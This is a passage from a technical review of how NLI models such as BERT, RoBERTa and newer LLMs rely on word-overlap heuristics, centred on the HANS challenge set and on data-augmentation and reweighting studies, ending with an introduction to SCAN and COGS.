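MultiNLI contains few examples that would train a model not to rely on overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted the training examples that support and contradict each heuristic. The last column uses these counts to give each rule's accuracy where it applies, which for lexical overlap is 2,158 / (2,158 + 261) = 0.892.

| Heuristic | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Accuracy of the rule |
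|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

The overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. Subtracting the subsequence counts from the overlap counts leaves the examples whose hypothesis skips or rearranges words from the premise. The overlap rule is least reliable on these examples, where 884 support it and 189 contradict it, for an accuracy of 82 percent.

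Even the 261 counterexamples may do little to discourage a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shallow rule that predicts contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. Without these 133 cases, the overlap rule is right in 2,158 of 2,286 cases, or 94.4 percent.

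Some of the other 128 counterexamples do depend on sentence structure. One has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". But 128 examples are only about 0.03 percent of the 392,702 in the training set. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, and getting all 128 wrong would hardly increase it.

The overlap rule in its strict form cannot account for BERT's 84 percent accuracy on MultiNLI, because it applies to only 2,419 pairs, about 0.6 percent of the training set. A graded version, in which more shared words make entailment more likely, could affect many more examples. McCoy and colleagues cite a study consistent with this version. In it, Naik and coauthors added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers the proportion of shared words without changing the correct label, and found evidence that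 models rely on overlap. The MultiNLI counts do not show how often the graded rule would be right.

Counterexamples are probably scarce because of the way people write hypotheses. In two training examples that McCoy and colleagues quote, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". A crowdworker can easily write a true hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, or a false one by adding "never", and so has little reason to write a false one by rearranging the premise's words. Because MultiNLI covers many genres, McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any dataset crowdworkers write in this way would make the heuristics attractive to models trained on it.

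### How HANS tests for the heuristics

To separate the heuristics from correct inference, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces, for example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

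Each heuristic includes the next, so the researchers kept the narrower cases out of the broader sets. No hypothesis in the overlap set is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and none in the subsequence set is a complete subtree. A model that followed only the constituent heuristic would therefore fail only the constituent set.

They also controlled the vocabulary. Given "The student read the book", a model could reject "The book read the student" because books do not read. HANS avoids such pairs by using nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, such as "lawyer", "doctor" and "saw". Other pairs depend on which constructions a verb allows. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model whose training examples only had "believed" before a noun would have no basis for rejecting it. The researchers therefore used only verbs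 that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in all the relevant constructions.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in these sentences. If "The actor was helped by the judge" is true, for example, the actor may also have helped the judge, but many readers would assume not. The researchers counted predictions of either "neutral" or "contradiction" as non-entailment.

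Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50 percent overall while getting every non-entailment pair wrong. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs therefore matters more than the overall score.

### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words across the two sentences without using word order. ESIM encodes sentences with LSTMs that read in both directions. SPINN, the tree-based design from the earlier work on sentence encoders, receives a parse tree along with each sentence. The fourth is the smaller BERT model. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on MultiNLI and then on the six parts of HANS.

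| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models were nearly perfect where the heuristics give the right answer. Where the heuristics give the wrong answer, nine of the twelve scores were below 10 percent and the highest was 16 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This pattern indicates that the models were following the heuristics rather than guessing or making random errors.

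Every model failed on all three heuristics, although the researchers had thought that each design might favor a different one: overlap for a model without word order, subsequences for a recurrent model, and constituents for a model that follows a tree. DA was bound to fail on swapped nouns, because the premise and hypothesis are identical without word order. ESIM has access to word order, but its scores were almost the same. SPINN was somewhat better at rejecting false subsequences and constituents, but it still accepted 94 percent of the false subsequences, so supplying parse trees that show those words do not form a unit was not enough to make it draw the right inferences.

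BERT's errors varied with sentence type. The table below gives its accuracy for each construction, on pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and on pairs where it does not.

| Construction | Example where the hypothesis does not follow | Accuracy, follows | Accuracy, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 77% | 39% |
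| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 100% | 25% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 100% | 0% |
| Clause after "unless", "if" or a similar word | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 100% | 50% |
| Main clause in such a sentence | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. → The doctors resigned. | 100% | 0% |

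Subject-object swaps, which have no matching entailment pairs in HANS, also had an accuracy of 0 percent.

On conjunctions, BERT rejected 39 percent of the invalid hypotheses but also 23 percent of the valid ones, so it distinguished between them only slightly. With conditional sentences, it often recognized that "Unless the senators ran" does not mean that the senators ran, but it never recognized that the main clause is conditional too. This could reflect an association with words like "unless" and "if" rather than a general treatment of conditional sentences.

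These numbers come from one fine-tuned copy of BERT, and McCoy and colleagues later found that other copies could do much better on swapped nouns. BERT's scores also improved greatly when the researchers added HANS-like examples to its training data, so the model's design does not make the failure inevitable.

### Whether HANS is simply too hard

McCoy and colleagues also tested 95 crowdworkers on HANS, since the models' low scores would mean little if people failed too. The workers' average accuracy was 76 percent. An earlier study had found 92 percent accuracy for crowdworkers on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well.

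But the workers' errors followed a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right on 75 percent of the entailment pairs and 77 percent of the non-entailment pairs, whereas the models were right on nearly all of the entailment pairs and almost none of the non-entailment pairs. If the difficulty of the sentences fully explained the models' errors, the models should also have missed many of the entailment pairs. Three linguists who had never seen HANS scored 97 percent, which indicates that the labels are sound and that a careful reader can work them out.

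The 76 percent describes only the more attentive half of the participants, because the researchers excluded another 105 workers for failing simple control questions. The remaining workers spent about nine seconds on each pair. Because the averages are balanced, a general preference for "entailment" cannot explain the human errors. People may still sometimes rely on overlap, though, since some of the sentences, especially in the subsequence set, resemble ones that readers often misinterpret.

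### Larger models and longer training

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. They measured reliance on overlap as accuracy on HANS overlap pairs where the heuristic works minus accuracy on those where it fails. A model that always followed the heuristic would have a gap of 100 points. Each result below is the median of six training runs.

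| Model | Passes through the training data | Accuracy, heuristic works | Accuracy, heuristic fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT, smaller | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT, larger | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT, larger | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
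| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

Greater size and longer training both reduced the gap, but accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples rose by no more than 1.5 points between one pass and six. Someone tracking only that accuracy would have had little reason to continue training.

However, a smaller gap does not always mean better inference. After six passes, the smaller BERT model predicted entailment for 62 percent of the valid hypotheses and 56.5 percent of the invalid ones. Its average accuracy over the two groups rose only from 50 to 53 percent, barely better than guessing. It had largely stopped following the heuristic but had not learned the correct rule. The larger RoBERTa model averaged 96 percent, so a model with no explicit parse tree can come close to solving this part of HANS.

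Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare examples, such as the few in MultiNLI that contradict the heuristic. As indirect evidence, they compared how well the pretrained models predicted ordinary and unusual sentences. The larger RoBERTa model had 33 percent lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than the smaller one on unusual sentences and 8 percent lower on ordinary ones. This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether learning better from rare examples causes the improvement on HANS.

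The improvement also did not carry over to every task. The larger RoBERTa model was trained to recognize paraphrases and tested on pairs of sentences that shared the same words. Even after six passes through the training data, it got 95 percent right when the two sentences had the same meaning but only 24 percent right when their meanings differed, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

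### Overlap errors in meaning graphs

If overlap errors come from the surface form of sentences, a representation that explicitly marks who did what to whom might prevent them. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tested this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and labeled relations. In the graph for "The judge advised the scientist", labels mark the judge as giving the advice and the scientist as receiving it. Swapping the two nouns in the sentence swaps their labels but keeps the same concepts.

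They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MultiNLI using text alone, graphs written out as text, or both, and averaged the results over ten runs. HANS accuracy was 52 percent with text, 51 percent with graphs and 47 percent with both. The model predicted entailment for about 95 percent of HANS pairs with text alone and 98 percent with graphs alone, so it made slightly more overlap errors with graphs. One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the opposite label, but the main text and the table of predictions both say entailment.

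Sentences with swapped nouns produce graphs that share nearly all their symbols, and Min and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate shared symbols with entailment. The relevant structure was explicit in the input, but training on MultiNLI did not require the model to use it. An automatic parser produced the graphs, so parsing errors may explain some of the failures, but they can hardly explain why the model predicted one label so uniformly.

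Combining text and graphs had the opposite effect but did not improve accuracy. The model predicted non-entailment for 87 percent of HANS pairs, including pairs where the first sentence entails the second, such as "Clearly the bankers waited" and "The bankers waited".

Min and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a large model that OpenAI released in 2024, using instructions instead of fine-tuning. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 82 percent on HANS from text, 70 percent from graphs and 87 percent from both. They attribute the improvement with both to the graphs exaggerating surface differences, which made the model answer "no" more often.

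The results only partly support this. Adding graphs to the text produced 1,759 more "no" answers on HANS and about 1,500 more correct answers, so most of the additional "no" answers must have been right. Many of GPT-4o's original errors were therefore false predictions of entailment, as the overlap heuristic would produce. But adding graphs lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 91 to 75 percent, which suggests a broader shift toward "no" rather than better inference.

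### HANS scores for newer models

Large language models usually perform tasks from instructions and perhaps a few examples in the prompt, and developers rarely report NLI scores for them. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion weights and several Mistral models, all of which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt, but improved with examples and with size. The researchers also searched the pretraining data of two similar models and found almost no text from HANS, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

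More recent studies mostly cover older or smaller models. The table shows their HANS accuracy in percent, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | How it learned the task | Overall | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Examples in the prompt | 52.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| OLMo 2 32B | Fine-tuning on 128 MultiNLI examples | 61.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
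| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on a small part of MultiNLI | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on a small part of MultiNLI | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions only | 82 | Not reported | Not reported |

The Llama and Qwen results in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are the most informative because the paper reports them separately for each label. Both models scored about 92 percent or more on MultiNLI, yet predicted entailment for more than half of the HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. A training method that uses written descriptions of correct and misleading ways to solve the task raised accuracy on these pairs to only 47.5 percent for Llama and 50.3 percent for Qwen, about what guessing would achieve. Models far larger than BERT can thus still show the same imbalance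 after fine-tuning, though in a weaker form.

The OLMo score comes from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* by Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025). When they fine-tuned the same model on photo captions from SNLI instead, it reached 66.7 percent. They also tracked accuracy on several challenge sets during training and, after accounting for ordinary accuracy, found no consistent relation between results on different sets. Progress on HANS therefore does not guarantee progress on other unfamiliar sentences, or the reverse.

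The Gemma score comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Amplifying the parts of the model that help process certain syntactic links raised accuracy to 54.9 percent, a small gain for a model close to chance. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard fine-tuning still scores 52 percent on HANS and about 10 percent on overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

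There appear to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest recent evidence concerns other shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on MultiNLI after removing all the nouns or shuffling the words, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. The four open-weight models kept 47 to 70 percent of it without nouns and 32 to 52 percent with shuffled words. If a model still answers correctly after the words are shuffled, it can hardly have needed the sentence's hierarchical structure.

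The models kept much less of their advantage on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore attribute the difference to cues in MultiNLI, such as negation words that signal contradiction. To check that the models had not memorized the examples, the researchers assembled 368 new examples from recent Wikipedia text. Two language models from outside the study wrote most of the hypotheses. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on new examples in MultiNLI's style than on new examples without its known cues.

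Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before answering, kept a similar share of its advantage on MultiNLI (43 percent) and ANLI (38 percent) when tested without nouns. The result covers only 400 examples per task, but it is a reason not to assume that reasoning models would make the same errors on HANS as a fine-tuned Llama or Qwen.

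## Missing information and unused information

BERT's errors on HANS could mean that it did not encode which noun is the subject of a sentence, or that it encoded this information but did not use it to predict entailment.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) named these two explanations. Representational inadequacy means that the pretrained vectors lack some of the syntactic information the task requires. Missed connection means that the vectors contain the information, but MultiNLI has too few examples showing how syntax affects inference. Both can be true of one model, since it may have learned some constructions in pretraining and not others.

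Adding corrective examples to the training set should affect the two cases differently. If the model encodes the information but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make the model use it, and other constructions should improve too. If the information is missing, the model has to learn each construction from the beginning, so it should need many examples and improve mostly on the constructions they illustrate.

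### Adding 30,000 examples

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from the 30 HANS templates, none of which appeared in HANS. They added these pairs to MultiNLI and retrained their four models. BERT, ESIM and SPINN then did very well on HANS.

The exception was DA, which has no access to word order. It still did poorly on constructions that require more than a bag of words, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4 to 66.0 percent. More examples could not enable it to distinguish sentences that differ only in word order, because its representations lack that information.

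The success of the other three models is harder to interpret. Their training data included 1,000 examples from every template, which may be enough to learn each construction from scratch. ESIM and SPINN improved without BERT's pretraining, so a large gain from this many examples does not show that a model already had the relevant syntax. The models could also have memorized the templates.

To check for memorization, McCoy and colleagues left some constructions out of the added examples and tested the models on them. BERT did well on withheld sentences that began with an adverb. It recognized that "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" entails that they did, and that the same sentence with "probably" does not. But it got every withheld passive with a valid hypothesis wrong. The training set still included passives with invalid hypotheses, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned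 to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive, which would be another shallow heuristic in place of the first.

They also tested BERT on another group's comparisons, in which the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. The added examples improved accuracy greatly on short sentences but only modestly on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. The transfer to a new construction favors the missed connection explanation, but the effect of length is a reason for caution, because a model that had learned to check which noun is the subject should do so in longer sentences too.

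### A model that receives the parse tree

SPINN gets the parse tree as part of its input, so it has the sentence's structure from the start. In the earlier study of sentence encoders, tree roles also fitted SPINN's vectors better than a bag of words did. Yet SPINN accepted the great majority of the invalid hypotheses in HANS.

The two studies used different copies of SPINN. The good fit came from a copy trained on SNLI, and the HANS failure came from a copy trained on MultiNLI, which may have encoded less structure. Bad parses probably did not cause the failure, because McCoy and colleagues inspected the parses for HANS and found them generally correct.

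SPINN has to combine the phrases of a sentence into a single vector, which could lose information about who did what. But SPINN succeeded once it was trained on HANS-like examples, so its design can preserve this information when training rewards it. Ordinary MultiNLI training rewarded it only a little.

SPINN was still somewhat better than ESIM and DA at rejecting false subsequences and constituents, although all three learned from the same examples. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI does contain some evidence against the heuristics, and that a model with a built-in bias toward tree structure can make better use of it. The difference is small for such a broad conclusion, and part of it may come from a greater tendency to answer "no", since SPINN also rejected more of the valid constituents.

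### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues used far fewer examples, all of the same kind. In their most successful method, they swapped the subject and object of sentences from MultiNLI and added each original and its swapped version to the training set as a premise and hypothesis that do not entail each other. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

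They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs, the largest about 0.3 percent of the size of MultiNLI. They did not check whether the pairs made sense, and some labels were doubtful. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model 15 times with each set and compared the results with 100 runs on MultiNLI alone. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84 percent throughout.

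The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on HANS overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

| Construction | No added pairs | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All five | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |

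With 405 pairs, BERT got every swapped sentence right. It also improved greatly on constructions the added pairs were not designed to illustrate. For example, it usually recognized that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists". Min and colleagues expected this result if BERT already encoded the relevant syntax and only lacked training that required using it. The main exception is passives, on which BERT hardly improved.

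The benefit spread much less to the other two heuristics. With the largest set, accuracy rose from 5 to 23 percent on invalid subsequences and from 13 to 18 percent on invalid constituents. BERT improved much more on one type of subsequence. Its accuracy in rejecting inferences like the one from "The managers heard the secretary resigned" to "The managers heard the secretary" rose from 2 to 50 percent. Judging these inferences depends on identifying the object of "heard", which is close to what the swapped sentences illustrate. Knowing the subject and object does not help with a word like "unless", so the small gain on constituents is only weak evidence against missed connection.

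With the largest set, BERT's accuracy also fell from 96 to 77 percent on valid overlap pairs, where the hypothesis does follow. The average over valid and invalid pairs therefore rose only from 62 to 75 percent, and some of the 45-point gain on invalid pairs came from answering "no" more often. A set of 405 pairs that mixed swapped sentences with passives gave a better balance, with 64 percent on invalid pairs and 92 percent on valid ones. Min and colleagues nevertheless describe swaps alone as the best method because that method scored higher on invalid pairs.

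A control experiment added pairs with the words of both sentences shuffled and a random label. These pairs could have discouraged BERT from relying on shared words without teaching it anything about grammar. Accuracy on invalid overlap pairs did not reliably improve, so general evidence that word overlap is unreliable was not enough.

### One hundred models from the same pretrained vectors

Some copies of BERT rejected swapped sentences fairly often without any added examples. The 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary MultiNLI rejected between 0 and 66 percent of these sentences, with an average of 19 percent, although all did about equally well on MultiNLI itself.

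All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights, so they started with the same syntactic information. They also saw the same training examples, in different orders. The pretrained weights probably contained the information the best copies used, because MultiNLI has few useful counterexamples from which to learn it. Other copies scored zero, so having the information is probably not enough to make a fine-tuned model use it. The pretrained representation seems to allow both rules, and small differences in fine-tuning determine which one a copy adopts.

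On valid overlap pairs, even the lowest-scoring copy was right 93 percent of the time, so the better copies were not simply answering "no" more often. Accuracy on invalid pairs ranged from 5 to 55 percent. A copy near the top of that range was only partly successful, but it did distinguish between valid and invalid hypotheses.

On MultiNLI, even the copies' individual answers were similar, with any two copies agreeing on 93.1 percent of examples on average. All 100 copies correctly answered 6,526 of the 9,815 examples in the development set, and all 100 got 526 others wrong. In one of the examples they all got wrong, a character in the premise leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. Such swaps occur naturally in MultiNLI, but they are too rare to affect overall accuracy much.

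McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that which one training reaches depends on the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the examples. Later work by Juneja and coauthors supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that Juneja and coauthors found that the copies that do well on invalid overlap pairs and those that do badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

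Brown and colleagues looked for the layers in which the two groups differ. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on invalid overlap pairs and combined the early layers of one copy with the late layers of another. The combined model should still work if both copies represent a sentence the same way where they are joined. Early layers were almost fully interchangeable, even between good and bad copies. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from one group and the rest from the other, MultiNLI accuracy dropped sharply. Combining copies from the same group barely lowered accuracy, wherever they were joined.

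They conclude that all the copies build generally useful features in their early layers and come to rely on overlap or syntax only in their final layers. This fits missed connection well, but they measured the combined models on MultiNLI, where both rules usually give the right answer. A more direct test would join the early layers of a bad copy to the late layers of a good one and measure accuracy on HANS. If the combined model rejected swapped sentences as often as the good copy does, the bad copy's early layers must have kept the information needed to do so.

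Passives again differed from the other constructions. Across the 100 copies, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent on prepositional phrases and from 9 to 67 percent on relative clauses, but never exceeded 4 percent on passives. Chance variation in fine-tuning sometimes led BERT to use sentence structure in the other constructions, but never in passives.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

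The vectors may contain the relevant syntax in a form that is hard to extract. A simple computation on BERT's vectors may be enough to detect shared words, while working out who did what may take several steps. If both features help on the training examples, a model may rely on the one that is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues (2021) found two predictors of how much a feature influences a model's decisions: how extractable the feature is after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for using it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), which summarizes their result this way, extends it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labeled examples.

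This makes the contrast between missing and unused information a matter of degree. A model would need a lot of evidence in the training data before it relied on a feature that is very hard to extract, so the feature might seem absent. Adding swapped sentences increases the evidence for syntax. More extensive pretraining could make syntax easier to extract, so that the few counterexamples in MultiNLI have more effect. That would explain why RoBERTa does much better than BERT on HANS after fine-tuning on the same data, though HANS scores alone do not measure extractability.

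*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) separates learning to extract a linguistic feature from acquiring a preference for using it. In its main experiments, after models passed control tests, the researchers fine-tuned them on sentences that a linguistic rule and a surface rule (such as whether "the" came before "a") classified equally well. The models' later choices therefore showed which kind of rule they preferred. The paper concludes that pretraining can produce a preference for linguistic rules, but only with abundant data. A model could thus go through a stage where it can extract syntactic features but still prefers surface ones.

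### Changing the training signal

Researchers can also change the weight of each existing example without adding any sentences. *UNMASK*, a 2026 study of shortcuts in text classifiers, first identified surface patterns that BERT and RoBERTa relied on. GPT-4o proposed patterns such as "more than half of the words overlap", then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. If the edit lowered the probability that a classifier gave to the label associated with the pattern, the study counted the pattern as one the classifier used.

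BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa used six. Both used all three patterns that involve word overlap, which supports the idea that models follow a graded version of the overlap heuristic on ordinary sentences. Yet the same RoBERTa model, with standard fine-tuning, correctly classified 80.5 percent of the HANS overlap pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow. A model can therefore treat shared words as evidence of entailment and still reject many hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise.

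The study then tried several methods of reducing this reliance. One of them, called product of experts, uses a second, very simple model that sees only the surface patterns. During training, examples that the simple model already predicts confidently count for less, so the main model learns more from those that the patterns do not explain. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for BERT on HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

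| Heuristic | Standard fine-tuning | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 54.3 ± 18.9 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 15.3 ± 2.7 |
| Constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 1.9 |

The scores imply that accuracy on valid pairs fell only from about 99 to about 95 percent, so a shift toward answering "no" explains little of the improvement. Because the method reweighted MultiNLI instead of adding swapped sentences, most of what BERT needed to reject these hypotheses must have come from its pretraining or the original training examples. However, 54 percent is a rough estimate from only three runs with a large spread, and the best of the 100 ordinary copies of BERT scored about the same.

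Making a model rely less on overlap does not always make it use syntax. Another method in *UNMASK* retrained only the final classification layer, on a sample that balanced the surface patterns across labels. On average, this reduced the effect of removing the patterns by 62 percent, compared with 52 percent for product of experts. But it did not make BERT more robust on HANS, and it lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points.

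*UNMASK* attributes this to the limits of a single layer, which cannot reweight syntactic patterns spread over three labels. Brown and colleagues' results suggest another possible reason. If copies of BERT settle on the overlap rule in the last quarter of their layers, the syntactic information may no longer be accessible at the classification layer. In that case, a new classification layer could not recover it, even if earlier layers still contained it.

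Gao and colleagues changed the training signal with written instructions. For each example, their method computes the model's error in three versions: the plain example (L₀), the example with a description of the right way to solve the task (L₊), and the example with a description of a misleading way (L₋). Training then minimizes

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ sets the weight of the descriptions and γ is 0.1. The minus sign means that training discourages the model from reaching the correct answer under the misleading description. The test examples include no descriptions, so any benefit has to come from what the model learned.

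They first tried this on an artificial problem in which no information is missing. The training examples were calculations such as f(17, 21) = 19, which fit two rules equally well: add 2 to the first number, or subtract 2 from the second. For f(17, 5), the two rules give 19 and 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first-number rule in 65.3 percent of test cases and the second-number rule in 34.7 percent. When descriptions favored the first-number rule, the model followed it in 96.3 percent of cases, and when they favored the second-number rule, it followed that one in 100 percent. The model could read both numbers in every condition, so only the training signal determined which one it used.

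On HANS pairs where the hypothesis does not follow, the same method had a much smaller effect, adding 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Putting the helpful description in front of each training example, without the contrast, raised Llama's score by only 3.1 points and lowered Qwen's by 1.7. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the arithmetic examples support both rules equally, while MultiNLI's examples favor the overlap rule. A description may not be enough to outweigh those examples.

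### Whether added examples teach syntax or reveal it

The added examples may have taught BERT something new instead of making it use what it already encoded. A few hundred swapped sentences could teach it to answer "no" if the hypothesis reverses the order of two nouns. This positional heuristic requires no parse tree, and it would give the right answer on every subject-object swap.

A rule that rejects hypotheses with reversed nouns would also work on some of the other constructions. The hypothesis "The doctors saw the manager" reverses the order of the two nouns in its premise, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so improvement on such sentences is weak evidence that BERT learned syntax. But "The banker called the tourists" keeps the nouns in the order of its premise, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", and so does "The presidents saw the tourists", whose premise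 is "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists". BERT's accuracy on invalid hypotheses in these last two constructions rose to 83 and 81 percent, which the rule cannot explain.

On passives, however, training with 1,215 swapped pairs lowered BERT's average accuracy from 50 percent, the level of guessing, to 40 percent. Valid hypotheses for passives reverse the order of the nouns, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Invalid ones keep the order, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". After the training, BERT accepted 67 percent of the valid hypotheses and 87 percent of the invalid ones. A rule that rejects reversed nouns would produce errors in this direction, so the swapped sentences may have taught BERT partly about linear order. Noun order does not explain all the new errors,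 though, because accuracy also fell from 99 to 71 percent on valid pairs that keep the order, such as "The artists avoided the actors that performed" and "The artists avoided the actors".

Min and colleagues interpret the result on passives as a likely case of representational inadequacy. In their experiments, accuracy on invalid passives was still only 1 percent after BERT was trained with 1,215 examples of passivization. The passive sentence was the hypothesis in those examples but is the premise in HANS, so BERT may have learned the inference in only one direction. Min and colleagues also suggest that BERT may have learned to use word order only when a marker such as "by" is present.

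The larger RoBERTa model that Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned provides some further evidence for a gap in BERT's pretraining. With no added examples, it reached 92.4 percent on overlap pairs where the heuristic fails. Passives make up a fifth of those pairs in HANS, so the model must get at least 62 percent of them right, even if all its errors are on passives. MultiNLI is therefore enough for a model with better pretraining to learn to handle most passives. The smaller BERT model's failure probably has more to do with what it learned before fine-tuning, though RoBERTa's size and longer fine-tuning may also have helped.

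For the other constructions, the best evidence that BERT already had the relevant syntax comes from models that received no new sentences. Some of the 100 ordinary copies rejected most swapped sentences. Min and colleagues also list an earlier product-of-experts version of BERT that scored 62 percent on invalid overlap pairs and 94 percent on valid ones. It averaged 78 percent, slightly higher than the 75 percent BERT reached with 1,215 swapped pairs. They caution that such methods are not directly comparable with theirs, but given this result, it is hard to argue that the swapped sentences supplied the missing knowledge.

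A stricter test would give the same few hundred sentences to a network without pretraining, such as ESIM. If ESIM also improved on relative clauses and conjunctions, the added sentences would be enough to teach the rule. If it improved only on swaps, BERT's wider improvement would have to come from pretraining. Min and colleagues tested only BERT, and McCoy and colleagues gave ESIM 30,000 examples that covered every construction in HANS, so neither experiment provides this comparison.

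## Compositional generalization: what SCAN and COGS test

BERT had processed billions of words before researchers tested it on swapped nouns, so it is hard to say which constructions it had already learned. Training a network from scratch on a small artificial language removes this uncertainty. The researcher controls every training sentence, and can withhold particular combinations of words or phrases and then test the network on them. SCAN and COGS are two widely used datasets of this kind. They test compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts.

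A combination can be new in several ways. In lexical generalization, a familiar word appears in a new place, as when "hedgehog" is only a subject in the training set and then appears as an object in the test. In structural generalization, a type of phrase appears in a new place. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" may appear only as objects in training and then as subjects in the test. A test sentence may also be longer or more deeply nested than any in the training set.

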